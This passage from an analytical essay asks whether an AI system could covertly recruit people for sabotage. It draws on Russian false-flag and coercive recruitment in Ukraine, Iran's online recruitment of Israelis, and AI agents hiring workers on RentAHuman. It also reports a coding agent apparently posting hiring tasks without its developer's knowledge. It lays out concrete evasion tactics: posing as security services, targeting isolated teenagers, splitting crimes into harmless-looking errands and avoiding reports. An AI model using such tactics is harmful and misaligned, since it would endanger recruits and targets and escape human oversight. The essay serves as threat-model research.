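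An AI could not buy a long relationship with a recruit, though it might build one. Russian services have often started from existing relationships. ICCT describes a common pattern in which someone who stayed in occupied Ukraine and now works for the GRU contacts refugees they knew before the war. A Polish case shows how long a relationship can last. InternetUA's *Суд у Польщі виніс вирок подружжю росіян за шпигунство для ФСБ* (2026) reports that a court sentenced Igor R., a Russian, to seven years for spying and for his part in sending another parcel, which contained explosives and turned up in a courier's warehouse in July 2024. According to prosecutors, he had informed on Russian opposition activists for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, in 2022.

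An AI could similarly give small jobs to many people and keep those who did well. It would have to do this for months or years without any of them leading police or its developers back to it. Recruits may also disobey someone they have known for a long time. If Chebanenko is telling the truth, he refused the most important instruction even though it came from a friend.

Refuge is the hardest of the four to replace. An AI could buy a recruit a plane ticket, but it could not make the destination country refuse extradition. Kešmer's *Kako je Rus uhapšen u BiH završio u jednoj od europskih istraga* reports that Alexander Bezrukavy, a Russian defendant in the Warsaw trial, reached Bosnia, which extradited him to Poland in 2025. Going home does not guarantee refuge either. In September 2025, Serbia arrested 11 of its own citizens over provocations in France and Germany that French authorities link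 to Russia.

Many recruits take the work anyway. About half of the perpetrators in ICCT's data travelled to the target country for the job and left right afterwards. Most of these travellers earned only a few hundred euros. An AI could presumably find people willing to accept similar terms. Refuge matters more for organisers and for experienced people like the railway attacker, whom an intelligence service may want to use again.

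A large criminal organisation might also have been able to carry out these attacks, since it can store and smuggle things, find explosives and call on people it trusts. An AI that hired one could get much of what it needed from a single supplier, but would depend on people who might cheat it or sell information about it. Russia can also offer recruits things that a criminal organisation cannot. ICCT found that several people whom Russia had convicted or wanted for crimes disappeared from its wanted lists and later turned up in Europe as saboteurs. An AI could make a similar offer only if a government agreed to honour it.

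## False-flag recruitment in Ukraine: people who do not know whom they serve

Unlike the couriers in the parcel plot, who say they did not know what they were carrying, some recruits in Ukraine know what they are doing but are wrong about whom they are doing it for. They burn a stranger's door or try to shoot an officer because they believe the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) wants it done, when the order comes from Russia. This false-flag recruitment produces *unwitting recruits*, people who do not know the real purpose of a task or who ordered it.

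Russian recruiters pose as employers, volunteers and law enforcement officers, and use dating sites to gain people's trust, according to the SSU's *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor*. A recruiter posing as an employer has to offer money. One posing as a girlfriend can collect personal details, and one posing as an officer can threaten prison, so recruiters often use these two disguises together.

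### From a dating chat to an arrest

*He set fire to "traitor’s" apartment under orders of fake SSU agents*, a report on the news site Censor.NET, gives the Kyiv City Prosecutor's Office's account of one such case. A 20-year-old man met a girl online and exchanged messages with her for some time. They agreed to meet, and she asked him for taxi money. He sent it, but she never came.

Instead he got a call from someone who claimed to represent the SSU. The caller said that the girl was under arrest for working with Russia, and that he had financed the enemy by sending her money. The caller told him he could avoid prosecution by carrying out a "special service" task, which was to set fire to a traitor's front door. The man bought what he needed and received a photograph of the supposed traitor. Once he had the address, he burned the door, and police detained him. The prosecutors do not mention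 any payment.

According to the SSU, two men in Zaporizhzhia who were not acting together were deceived with almost the same story. Each met a "girl" through Telegram, then heard from a fake officer that she was in custody, and agreed to start fires in exchange for her release. One tried to burn a communications facility and the other a civil registration office. Officers caught both within 24 hours.

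An arsonist has an obvious reason to say he thought he was helping his country. Prosecutors treated all three men as suspects in arson, which carries up to ten years in prison, while treason under martial law carries 15 years or life. Investigators in Kyiv were still checking whether the young man's story was credible and whether he had set other fires. *AI made me do it*, another Censor.NET report, describes a man in the Sumy region who told a court that prompts from an AI had encouraged him to burn soldiers' vehicles. The court gave this claim no weight and sentenced him to seven years. Investigators had found that an unidentified person online had offered him money.

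People who were approached but did nothing wrong are better witnesses, because they have nothing to excuse. In *Parubii’s assassination was planned for year* (Bodnia, 2026), Andrii Shvets, who heads the SSU's main investigative directorate, says that almost every day one of them sends him a summons and asks whether it really came from his investigators.

### What the callers knew in advance

The recruiters' other common opening is a forged summons. It arrives through a messaging app and, according to the SSU, carries the forged signatures of senior officials. Shvets said the forgeries give the SSU's general address, a room where no investigators work, and ranks that do not exist. A supposed officer then calls and offers to help close the case.

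The SSU looked into how the callers had chosen their targets and found that some targets had bought Russian-made medicines from an online shop in Kharkiv in 2023. Russian services had apparently obtained the shop's data, so a caller could tell a customer how much they had spent, accuse them of financing the enemy's army, and threaten them with prison. Because the purchase was real, the criminal case must have sounded real too. The caller's first request might be only to photograph a Ukrainian who was supposedly working for Russia.

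Recruiters also collect their own data. Zoria (2026) reports in *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait* that Russian intelligence runs fake government pages and gathers information on the Ukrainians who subscribe to them.

The Kyiv case suggests that a patient recruiter without a stolen database can get a target to supply the compromising information himself. Nothing in the prosecutors' account indicates that the recruiter knew much about the young man when the chat began. The request for taxi money created the "crime" that the caller then accused him of. Stolen data probably still lets recruiters reach more people faster.

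### Threats in place of pay

Most people who carry out attacks for Russia in Ukraine still do it for money, according to Shvets, though some never get paid. The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (2025) describes a 17-year-old in Odesa who accepted an offer of about $200 to burn a military vehicle. He burned a family's car with camouflage paint, and nobody paid him.

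A recruiter who uses threats does not have to promise money and may collect some. Some targets have sold homes or cars to pay the people threatening them. Andrii Nebytov, deputy head of Ukraine's National Police and the main source for Kravchenko's *Over 30 terrorist attacks and 11 poisonings of military personnel*, traces the scheme to fraudulent call centres in occupied territory. The callers used to pose as SSU officers mainly to extort money, and police are investigating 449 such frauds. Callers now use the same script to recruit people.

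Ordinary criminals may be able to recruit people this way without a state behind them. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years* (2025) reports that Galina Ivanova, 76, set fire to a minivan near a Russian military recruitment office in November 2023 while on the phone to someone she believed was an FSB officer. She had received hundreds of calls, which the report attributes to phone scammers. The case is not conclusive, because nobody seems to have established who the callers were, and Ukraine's military intelligence acknowledges running similar operations in Russia.

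Threats can also keep a recruit from leaving. In Slidstvo.Info's *From recruiting a teenager to sending explosives by post*, an SSU source said that handlers had begun to blackmail some minors who realised they were doing something wrong and tried to stop. Minors fear their parents' reaction as well as the police.

A threat made in someone else's name is vulnerable because the target can check it. The SSU publishes a free phone number, and one call to it ends the scheme. A handler who honestly offers money for arson risks being refused or betrayed, but not being caught impersonating someone.

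### Borrowing a cause

Some false-flag recruits act out of conviction. In July 2026, a 69-year-old man from Kharkiv tried to kill Ihor Obolensky, who commands the Khartiia Corps of Ukraine's National Guard. According to the SSU, a Russian handler posing as an SSU officer had told him that Obolensky worked for the enemy. As proof, the handler sent an AI-generated image of Obolensky in Red Square wearing a T-shirt with the letter Z, a symbol of Russia's invasion. A courier brought the gun. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reports that the man approached Obolensky from behind, but the gun did not fire.

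LB.ua's *Russia recruits elderly people for sabotage in Ukraine* reports another case, mentioned by Olena Semykina, an adviser to the acting head of the SSU, in which a retired serviceman sincerely believed he was working for Ukraine. Such a person may be willing to do more than someone who wants $200, and Russia benefits from his loyalty to Ukraine.

Russian-backed recruiters have used other people's causes in Britain too. ICCT describes a network of Telegram channels that appeared after the 2024 riots and posed as far-right groups. The channels encouraged attacks on mosques and Muslims, and offered £100 for videos of mosques being vandalised and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. ICCT links the network to Islamophobic graffiti on several Islamic sites in London in January 2025. In another case, after a recruit failed to burn down a house, Russian handlers posted a bounty in a white supremacist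 group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there.

The British channels needed no personal data because they advertised to all their readers. But they could not threaten specific people, and graffiti is a much less serious crime than an assassination attempt.

### An AI under a false flag

These cases are the strongest support so far for the argument that an AI could direct people. Dylan Earl seems to have been drawn to Wagner's fame, which an AI would lack, but a false flag would let it use the reputation of a real agency or movement. The recruit would not need to be loyal to the AI, and the AI would not need to be able to promise citizenship or refuge. The argument also depends less on its second premise, that an AI can produce both text and payment, because a frightened recruit may work without pay.

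The Kyiv recruiter also did nothing that would be hard for current AI systems, which can keep up a flirtatious chat for weeks and speak convincingly on the phone. The fake image of Obolensky shows that handlers already use AI for part of the deception. In that plot, though, a person chose the victim and arranged for the gun.

An AI would have more trouble getting the personal data. It could try to buy or steal a customer database or, like the supposed girlfriend, get each target to incriminate themselves. A capable system could probably do either, but both take time and leave traces. For attacks on particular people, it would also need to know where to find them, which an intelligence service can supply.

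An AI may know a great deal about Ukraine, but the fake officer's threat would be hard to reuse elsewhere. It works because Ukraine is at war and people there know that helping Russia is a serious crime. Someone in Leicestershire told by a supposed MI5 officer to burn a neighbour's door would probably be puzzled. An AI would have to find a fear or hatred that was already strong in the place where it wanted something done, as the British channels did when they built on the riots.

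A false flag also limits what a recruiter can ask for, because the task has to make sense coming from the supposed employer. A security service might want a traitor watched, but a request from one to install a rack of computers in a rented warehouse would seem odd. For that task, an AI would do better to pose as an ordinary company.

### How many people report an approach

Ukraine publishes several counts of attacks and of recruitment attempts. The earlier chatbot figure below comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*. The number of detentions comes from Eurochild, a children's rights network that cites the SSU.

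| | Count | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts of sabotage and terrorism recorded | Over 300 (249 solved, 84 prevented) | 2026, to about August | SSU |
| Terrorist acts registered | 31, plus 14 prevented | 2026, to August | Kravchenko |
| False-flag recruitment attempts uncovered | "Dozens" | 2026, to July | SSU |
| Children who reported an approach | 260 | Probably since 2024 | Kravchenko |
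| Reports to the SSU's chatbot (earlier figure) | Over 5,000 | To April 2025 | Euromaidan Press |
| Reports to the SSU's chatbot (later figure) | About 18,000 | To February 2026 | LB.ua |
| People detained | Over 700, about a quarter of them minors | Spring 2024 to end of 2025 | Eurochild |

The first two rows differ so much because the police count only terrorist acts. The 260 children probably did not all come forward in 2026, because months earlier Ukrinform's *Police receive over 130 reports of Russian intel attempting to recruit minors* gave a total for the period since 2024. "Dozens" of false-flag attempts is few compared with 300 attacks, which fits Shvets's view that most recruits work for money. That figure surely leaves out people who were too frightened or ashamed to tell anyone.

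The children's reports have clearly helped. Nebytov said they prevented attacks in which minors were to take part. But Russia has kept trying. The police counted 45 terrorist acts in 2026 by August, including those they prevented, compared with 61 in all of 2025. Semykina said in February that the SSU prevents 80% of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with 84 out of more than 300.

### What mass reporting would mean for an AI

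An AI that approached strangers would have to contact many people to find one who agreed, and some of the others would report it. Suppose each person agrees with probability *p* and reports the approach with probability *r*, independently of everyone else. On average, *r*/*p* people would report the AI before it got its first recruit. Its chance of getting one before anyone reported it would be *p*/(*p* + *r*).

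Nobody has measured *p* or *r*, but the Ukrainian figures allow a crude guess at their ratio. Dividing 18,000 chatbot reports by 700 detentions gives about 26 reports for each recruit. At that ratio, an AI would have less than a 4% chance of finding one recruit before the first report, and there would be about 130 reports for every five recruits. The figures from April 2025, when the SSU had detained just over 600 people, give a ratio of about eight and a chance of about 11%.

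These ratios could easily be wrong by a large factor. Some reports must be duplicates or mistakes, and police have not caught every recruit, so the true ratio may be lower. But many people report to the police or by phone instead of using the chatbot, which would raise it. Only a very large error would make it likely that an AI could recruit several strangers without anyone reporting it.

It is less certain how much a report would hurt the AI. A report does Russia little harm, because the handler is out of reach and can open another account. An AI has no territory to hide in, so if investigators traced an approach to the computers it was running on, the company that owned them could switch it off. But a false flag would mislead the investigators as well as the recruit. A Ukrainian officer who read about another fake SSU caller would naturally blame Russia, and an AI's approaches could go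 unnoticed among thousands of others. The AI would be in more danger in a place where such calls are rare, or if it made enough of them for someone to notice what they had in common.

An AI could also try to choose people who are unlikely to report the contact. The SSU source told Slidstvo.Info that recruiters befriend teenagers who have trouble at home and few friends, sometimes for a long time before setting the first task. This takes a human recruiter many hours. An AI could keep up thousands of these friendships at once, which is probably its greatest advantage over a state in this kind of recruitment.

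But a recruit who has agreed may still go to the authorities. Ukrainian courts can release people from liability for treason if they voluntarily report their contact with a foreign state. Slidstvo.Info found that two recruits of one handler, whom they knew as "Lisa", had gone free under this rule. One of them, a man from Lviv, had given the SSU his correspondence with her. He later lost faith in the investigation and, by his own account, tried to find out where she was and arrange a meeting. He received a suspended sentence for handling explosives on his own initiative. "Lisa" was in Russia, beyond his reach, but an AI dealing with someone like him might not be as safe.

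People's willingness to report also depends on what they have been told to expect. The SSU advertises its chatbot, and police officers lecture in schools and give pupils their phone numbers. ZMINA's *Forty-four cases of child recruitment by Russian special services uncovered* (2026) gives 19 cases for the Kharkiv region in each of 2024 and 2025, but six in 2026 up to early July. The drop may reflect this campaign, though some of it may just be cases that have not come to light yet. In a country without such a campaign, people would probably report an AI's recruitment attempts less often at first. Reporting might then increase, since each report would give the authorities more detail to put in a public warning.

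## Iran's online recruitment of Israelis: many recruits, few serious results

Iran is probably closer to an AI's position than any other state that recruits online. It has money and knows which Israelis it wants dead, but has no embassy in Israel and few people there, so its handlers rely mostly on messages and cryptocurrency. Dozens of Israelis have worked for them, photographing many buildings and burning some cars, but as far as is publicly known, they have killed nobody.

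### From graffiti to murder plots

*Spy Versus Spy*, a 2025 analysis by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, says Israeli intelligence saw a surge in Iran's recruitment of Israelis from early 2020. At first, recruits sprayed graffiti, put up posters and collected basic information about military bases and Israeli leaders. From mid-2024, handlers also asked recruits to commit arson and murder.

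Iranian handlers approach Israelis in bulk. In Ynetnews' *Small jobs, quick cash*, the legal reporter Gilad Cohen compares the method to fishing with a net instead of a rod, much like the "trash fishing" Kannik described in Europe. According to Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran*, handlers join WhatsApp and Facebook groups where Israelis look for freelance work. The security company Recorded Future (2026) thinks Iran's intelligence ministry almost certainly uses several online personas, including one called VIPEmployment, to solicit spying, sabotage and killings.

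New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, which found that nearly all the suspects were poor or marginalised and most were young. None had access to classified information or seemed to act from ideology. There have been exceptions since. In July 2026, prosecutors charged a man who had served in a classified army unit. In November they charged another man, who they say offered his services to Iranian agents on Telegram, partly for money and partly out of revenge over Gaza.

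Unlike the false-flag recruits in Ukraine, most of the Israeli recruits knew or suspected that they were working for Iran. The Washington Institute counted 31 plots by Israelis up to 2025, and this was true in 25 of them. Many recruits told themselves that their tasks didn't amount to real spying.

### A refusal, a long-running group and a trip to Iran

Alexander Granovsky, from Petah Tikva, worked for a Telegram contact for about three weeks in late 2024. He later admitted the charges in a plea agreement, so his case is better established than most. *Cash for chaos* (Cohen and Cohen, 2026) reports that he began by spraying slogans against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, for payments of hundreds of shekels (100 shekels is roughly $30). He then burned nine vehicles and received €900 in cryptocurrency for some of the fires. The contact also told him to buy a handgun. Granovsky said he would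 not kill or wound anyone, though he was prepared to shoot at homes.

Several smaller tasks also failed. He went to photograph a power station in Hadera, found heavy security, asked for more money and left when the handler refused. He bought an army uniform and later said someone had stolen it. He agreed to make petrol bombs, but said he could not follow the instructional video because it was in Ukrainian. Some of these explanations may have been excuses, and the handler had no way to check them.

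Police arrested him on 15 December 2024, and in September 2026 a court sentenced him to 13 and a half years. The Jerusalem Post's *Petah Tikva man sentenced to 13.5 years for aiding Iranian agent* reports that the prosecution called this the harshest sentence so far for someone Iranian agents recruited through social media. His lawyers said he acted for money and cited his drug addiction and poor mental health.

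The group that lasted longest consisted of seven people from northern Israel. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) describes them as immigrants from Azerbaijan, including a father and son. The police and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, say the group gathered information on military bases, ports and energy sites (The Algemeiner, *Israel Busts Spy Ring Acting for Iran, Security Services Say*, 2024). The Washington Institute says they had been spying for about two years when the authorities discovered them. By then they had moved on from military sites to watching a senior military figure, whom Iran had told them to kill.

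Fox News mentions a network of seven people, almost certainly this one, that reportedly received about $300,000. An even split would give each member about $43,000, or some $21,000 a year, which is closer to a wage than to the fees Granovsky got. All of this remains an allegation, as no verdict in the case has been reported.

The police and the Shin Bet say that two Turkish contacts introduced Moti Maman, a businessman in his seventies from Ashkelon, to an Iranian operative, so he was not really an online recruit. According to their timeline, as reported by the American think tank FDD (2024), he travelled to Turkey in April 2024 and spoke to the operative by phone. Smugglers took him into Iran the following month, and by 19 September he was in an Israeli court.

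*Israeli who spied for Iran sentenced to 10 years in prison* (Shirkani Kofman and Cohen, 2025) reports that Maman admitted entering Iran twice and discussing attacks, including the killing of Netanyahu, with intelligence agents. According to Israel National News, the judges found that he acted for money, received several thousand dollars and asked for a million. Other claims about him are only allegations, including one that Iran wanted him to intimidate Israelis who had accepted its tasks but not completed them. If that is true, Iran had a problem with unreliable recruits and thought it needed someone in Israel to deal with it.

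| | First contact to arrest | Reported pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granovsky | About three weeks | Hundreds of shekels for graffiti, €900 for some of the fires | 13½ years, after a plea agreement |
| Seven from northern Israel | About two years | About $300,000 in total | No reported verdict |
| Maman | About five months | €5,000 | 10 years, after admitting the charges; he appealed |

### How many recruits, and how many killings

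The most recent broad count comes from Shalev (2026), on the Israeli news site Mako. The 2025 figures below come from the Shin Bet's annual report, and IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* gives a running total of indictments.

| | Count | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis arrested on suspicion of working for Iran | Close to 100 | Two years to October 2026 | Shalev |
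| People charged with spying for Iran | At least 60 | October 2023 to about May 2026 | IBTimes UK |
| People charged with spying for Iran | 25 | 2025 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Iranian spying incidents thwarted | 120 | 2025 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Indictments for spying or serving an enemy | 197 | October 2023 to October 2026 | Shalev |
| Defendants already judged | 8 | To October 2026 | Shalev |

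The figure of 197 does not seem to be limited to Iran, so it can't be treated as a count of Iran's recruits. The number of arrests has probably passed 100. On 6 December 2026, the police and the Shin Bet announced that they had arrested six more people, including a soldier, some of whom used a Telegram group called "The Agents". Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026) reports that five of the six allegedly photographed places in three cities in October and November in exchange for cryptocurrency.

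Courts have confirmed only a small part of the alleged recruitment. Most of the eight defendants judged so far faced the lesser charge of contact with a foreign agent, not espionage, and prosecutors have closed some cases. Indictments can also allege less than the security services claimed. According to Ynetnews' *The Israeli Jews who spied for Iran are biggest infiltration in decades*, the services found that one recruit, Vladislav Victorsson, agreed to carry out an assassination and looked for weapons. The indictment, as Crissy describes it, accuses him of agreeing to consider an assassination.

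The number of assigned killings that recruits carried out appears to be zero. The Washington Institute found no successful assassination or targeted attack in its 31 plots, and the 2026 reports do not describe one. Nobody has published the number of killings that handlers assigned, so it is impossible to say what share recruits attempted. In the best-known cases, they got as far as preparation:

- The seven from northern Israel allegedly watched the military figure they were supposed to kill.
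- Benjamin Weiss, from Bnei Brak, allegedly followed a nuclear scientist as part of an assassination plot.
- Seven young men from Jerusalem allegedly had the killing of a scientist and a mayor as their main task.
- Fares Abu al-Hija travelled to the home of Yoav Gallant, a former defence minister, where police arrested him. Ynetnews reports that he got four and a half years for gathering intelligence on Gallant and other paid tasks for a Telegram handler called "Martin".

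Israeli authorities say they stopped several murder plots at the last minute, and Ilnai (2026), in *Inside the assassins serving Iran in Israel*, writes that at times only chance prevented a disaster. His account also covers Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Iran, which does not have to depend on strangers recruited through Telegram. Security services also have some reason to describe a plot they stopped as a near miss. But the absence of killings in two years is limited reassurance, because even one successful attack on a prime minister would change the assessment of the whole campaign.

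Iran may also have gained more from the small tasks than the arrests suggest. Its intelligence minister claimed in 2025 that its spy networks had obtained complete files on Israel's nuclear programme. The Washington Institute nevertheless judges that Iranian espionage has remained marginal.

### Why recruits stopped short of killing

A small task such as photographing a port takes an afternoon and looks like something a tourist might do. IBTimes UK reports that a 14-year-old received about $1,170 for filming, which is a lot of money for a child.

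Compliance did not fall steadily as the tasks became more serious. Granovsky went from slogans to nine fires within three weeks, but he would not hurt people. Other recruits may have had the same limit without telling their handlers, since someone who agrees to a task and then delays can keep collecting money for easier work.

Pay also rose much more slowly than risk, even for tasks Iran badly wanted done. This may be because neither side could trust the other with a large sum. A handler who pays for a murder in advance will probably lose the money, and a recruit who agrees to be paid afterwards cannot force the handler to pay. Maman asked for a million dollars and came home with €5,000. According to Crissy, he said during his interrogation that he did not know what he would have done if the Iranians had brought him the million.

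Arrests also partly explain the absence of killings. A recruit arrested while still watching a target might have gone on to attack or might have backed out. The seven from northern Israel allegedly watched buildings for two years without being detected, and the authorities found them once they started watching a person. Someone important enough for Iran to want dead is likely to have guards who notice strangers. The absence of killings therefore makes the recruits seem less willing to kill than they were.

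Recruits could be equally dependable at every step and still complete most small tasks but few large ones, because large tasks have more steps. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of failing because the recruit refuses, makes a mistake or gets arrested. A photography task with two steps would succeed 64% of the time, while a killing with ten steps would succeed 11% of the time. These numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which real steps are not.

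### Would a better handler get more?

Even a modest improvement in handling could matter most for the hardest tasks, if poor handling causes the failures. In the same calculation, reducing the chance of failure at each step from 20% to 10% would raise the success rate for photographs from 64% to 81% and more than triple the rate for killings, to 35%.

Some of Granovsky's failures were of this kind. An AI would have had no trouble with the language. It could have gone through the trip to Hadera with him beforehand and might have noticed that his explanations for failing were becoming suspicious.

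An AI handler might also win more loyalty by being available at any hour. Berger, an Israeli police officer quoted by WUZR, said that some recruits are looking for "a father figure or a friend" who listens without judging. An AI that filled that role might persuade a lonely recruit to accept tasks he would refuse from a brusque stranger. There is no evidence that such a friendship would persuade many people to kill, but the Iranian cases are a poor test because nothing in them suggests that the handlers tried hard to befriend recruits.

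Other failures had little to do with the quality of the messages. An AI could not have removed the guards at Hadera, and it would face the same distrust over large payments, probably with less money than Iran has. Being able to handle many more recruits at once might not help it much either. The Shin Bet says that Iranian plots to use Israelis as spies rose by 400% in 2025, to five times the previous year's number, according to The Jerusalem Post, yet none is known to have led to a killing. But Israel, like Ukraine, was running a public campaign against such recruitment, so having more recruits might achieve more elsewhere.

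The Washington Institute says that Israel vets and trains its recruits in Iran slowly, while Iran recruits anyone it can find online. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel's recruits helped to smuggle in vehicles that it used against Iranian air defences. This suggests that vetting and training recruits patiently gets better results, and an AI could be very patient. But Israel also had its own operatives inside Iran and weapons to give them, so better handling of recruits can explain only part of the difference in results.

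Iran seems to have looked beyond the Israelis it messaged online for people willing to kill, rather than relying on better messages. According to Ynetnews, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, says Iranian intelligence officers recruited foreign nationals for attacks on senior officials inside Israel. An AI would have fewer alternatives if it could not find a willing killer among the people it wrote to.

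The record is less reassuring about an AI that needed only small tasks done. The allegations against the seven from northern Israel suggest that a remote employer with enough money can keep a team working for two years, even when the work is illegal and the country is looking for spies. The people around a recruit can't be relied on to report them, either. In the December case, relatives and other citizens knew about the contact with Iran, and the published account does not mention any of them reporting it. If an AI could divide a project into jobs no more alarming than photographing a port, it might complete much of it before having to ask anyone for something they would refuse.

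## RentAHuman: a marketplace where AI agents hire people

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to search for people, book them and pay them to run errands through a website called RentAHuman. Photographing a shopfront for a stranger, for example, is an ordinary errand, unlike photographing a port for Iran, which is a crime. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the software engineer Alexander Liteplo developed the site with his co-founder, Patricia Tani.

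An agent connects to the site through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI systems access to outside tools. It can then search profiles by skill, location and hourly rate and book someone directly, or post a listing and choose among applicants. RentAHuman says the worker sends proof that the job is done, the customer reviews it, and the site releases the payment it held in escrow. People can also post tasks through a browser. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) mentions early tasks such as checking that a shop address exists, holding up a street sign for a photo and watering a tree that looks dry.

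RentAHuman is legal, but much of it works the way Privet Bot did on Telegram, including the demand for proof before payment. Escrow might also solve a problem that Russian handlers have not, because workers who know the site is holding the money do not have to trust an anonymous employer to pay.

### What software posted in the first two weeks

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026. The site gives each account an identifier that depends on how it connects, and these identifiers show that 99 listings came through programmatic channels (52 through the API and 47 through MCP). People apparently posted the other 204 through a browser, though software can operate a browser too.

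A person may still have decided to post a listing that arrives through a programmatic channel. People can write a short script that posts through the API, and an AI agent may ask its user before posting. The researchers found further signs of automation, such as near-identical titles and an account that posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. These are good evidence that software submitted the listings, but they don't show who decided what to ask for.

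Some listings told workers to send their results to a web address where software would collect them. A few gave the address 127.0.0.1, which on any computer refers to that same computer, so a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the result to their own machine. The researchers take this as a sign that an automated process wrote the listing without a person checking it. They are probably right, but the mistake also suggests that the process was unreliable.

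An account called "Cursor Agent" came closest to an AI hiring on its own initiative. It posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a programming tool, and the researchers think the developer using the tool may not have known. Another account, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." However, anyone can choose a display name, and the researchers could not rule out a person behind either account. Workers had even less information about who was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings.

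### Six kinds of abuse

Both researchers separately judged whether each listing raised a security concern. They disagreed on 24 and settled those by discussion, counting a listing as harmless if they still could not agree. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86. The researchers then sorted the listings that raised concerns into six kinds.

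| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median offer per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews and daily meetings as someone else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Find a named person in San Francisco and make contact |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with places for 500 people |
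| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The paper gives a median price of $25 per worker for this abuse, but that is the median for all the listings, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. Four of the six kinds of abuse cost $13 or less. States pay far more for arson, but arson is hardly comparable to providing an email account.

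The largest class is also the most debatable. It includes seven listings for phone calls to public organisations, such as a call to a library to confirm its opening hours, one listing for photographs of a glacier, and an agent's request for someone to meet a person at a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The researchers describe the Barcelona request as a complete path from software to a physical act, with a target, a place and a time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes more of what is clearly the same listing, which shows that the "target" was the agent's own user, David, who wanted a Pepsi.

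That doesn't seem like abuse, but the researchers' worry is reasonable, because a listing that sends a stranger to meet David looks much the same whether David asked for a drink or someone is trying to locate him.

Abuse of this sort predates AI agents. *Bad Job* (Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino, 2021), written for the US Federal Trade Commission, covers abusive work on small task sites, where it may be more common than on large ones. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse. Their own six kinds of abuse make up at most 12% of the RentAHuman listings, so the site may have been less abusive than an ordinary freelance site was years earlier.

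### Many applicants and very little work

The 303 listings had 12,049 places for workers, since one listing can have hundreds. Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications, but their breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953.

The paper also states that 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled. This can't be right, because 168 listings were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The detailed figures show that 295 is the number of places filled, out of 12,049, or about 2.4%. Nearly two-thirds of the filled places were in nine listings, mostly for social media campaigns. One table gives a lower rate of 0.8%, which would be roughly 100 places. Any combination of these figures gives at least 100 applications for each place filled.

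A filled place may not mean that anyone did the job or got paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no places filled. The researchers suspect that customers got what they wanted from applicants and then closed the listing. One of them tested this by applying for a job following an Instagram page, following it and sending a screenshot, and was neither accepted nor paid. One test can't show how common this is, and some customers may have lost interest. But escrow doesn't protect a worker who does the task before being hired.

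Reporters had similar trouble finding work. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* describes two days that Reece Rogers of WIRED spent on the site without earning anything. He asked for only $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself, including one from an agent called Adi, which offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

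The most sceptical account is an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, which Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises. A researcher, Christopher Helm, found the site's internal data unprotected and downloaded it in February. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and no profile had any bookings. Die Zeit also spoke to three people who said that a well-known bot, Memeothy, had hired them. All three had approached the bot first and dealt with it on X, not RentAHuman. The bot's slow replies to the newspaper suggested that a person was writing them.

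Artificial Studio sells AI tools and presents itself as the honest alternative, so its summary may be harsher than the original. The figures of zero bookings and 295 filled places may also both be correct, if the profiles counted only direct bookings and not workers accepted through listings. Still, both datasets show that very little work was taking place in February.

By late 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, which together listed over 100 countries. It had claimed 539,000 workers two weeks after launch and 776,000 people by July, so the number of profiles had almost stopped growing, unless the company was also deleting duplicates. Its home page does not list the number of completed jobs. The page still invites visitors to "give your AI a body", but most of its examples are jobs a human customer might want done, such as holding a sign on a busy corner or testing an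 app. On the available evidence, RentAHuman is mostly a place where people try to hire people, though software can use it too.

Willing workers were plentiful, but serious employers seem to have been scarce. Some workers applied for jobs that looked clearly suspicious. One request for new email accounts drew 87 applications, and the request for help with passcodes drew 79. These applicants might have backed out once they knew more, but an AI offering small payments for slightly dubious work would probably have found someone quickly.

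### A crime with nobody to blame

JURIST describes how someone could use such a site to learn a person's daily routine. An agent would ask one worker to report what time the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is parked outside a house at night. Each worker would do something ordinary, and only the agent and whoever instructed it would know how the errands fit together. Organisers of the parcel fires also divided the work so that couriers knew little, but an agent could write hundreds of these errands in minutes and post them openly.

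Krook asks who would be guilty if the errands added up to a crime. His analysis, which is mainly of UK law, has three parts:

- A worker who does not know about the crime is an "innocent agent". In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.
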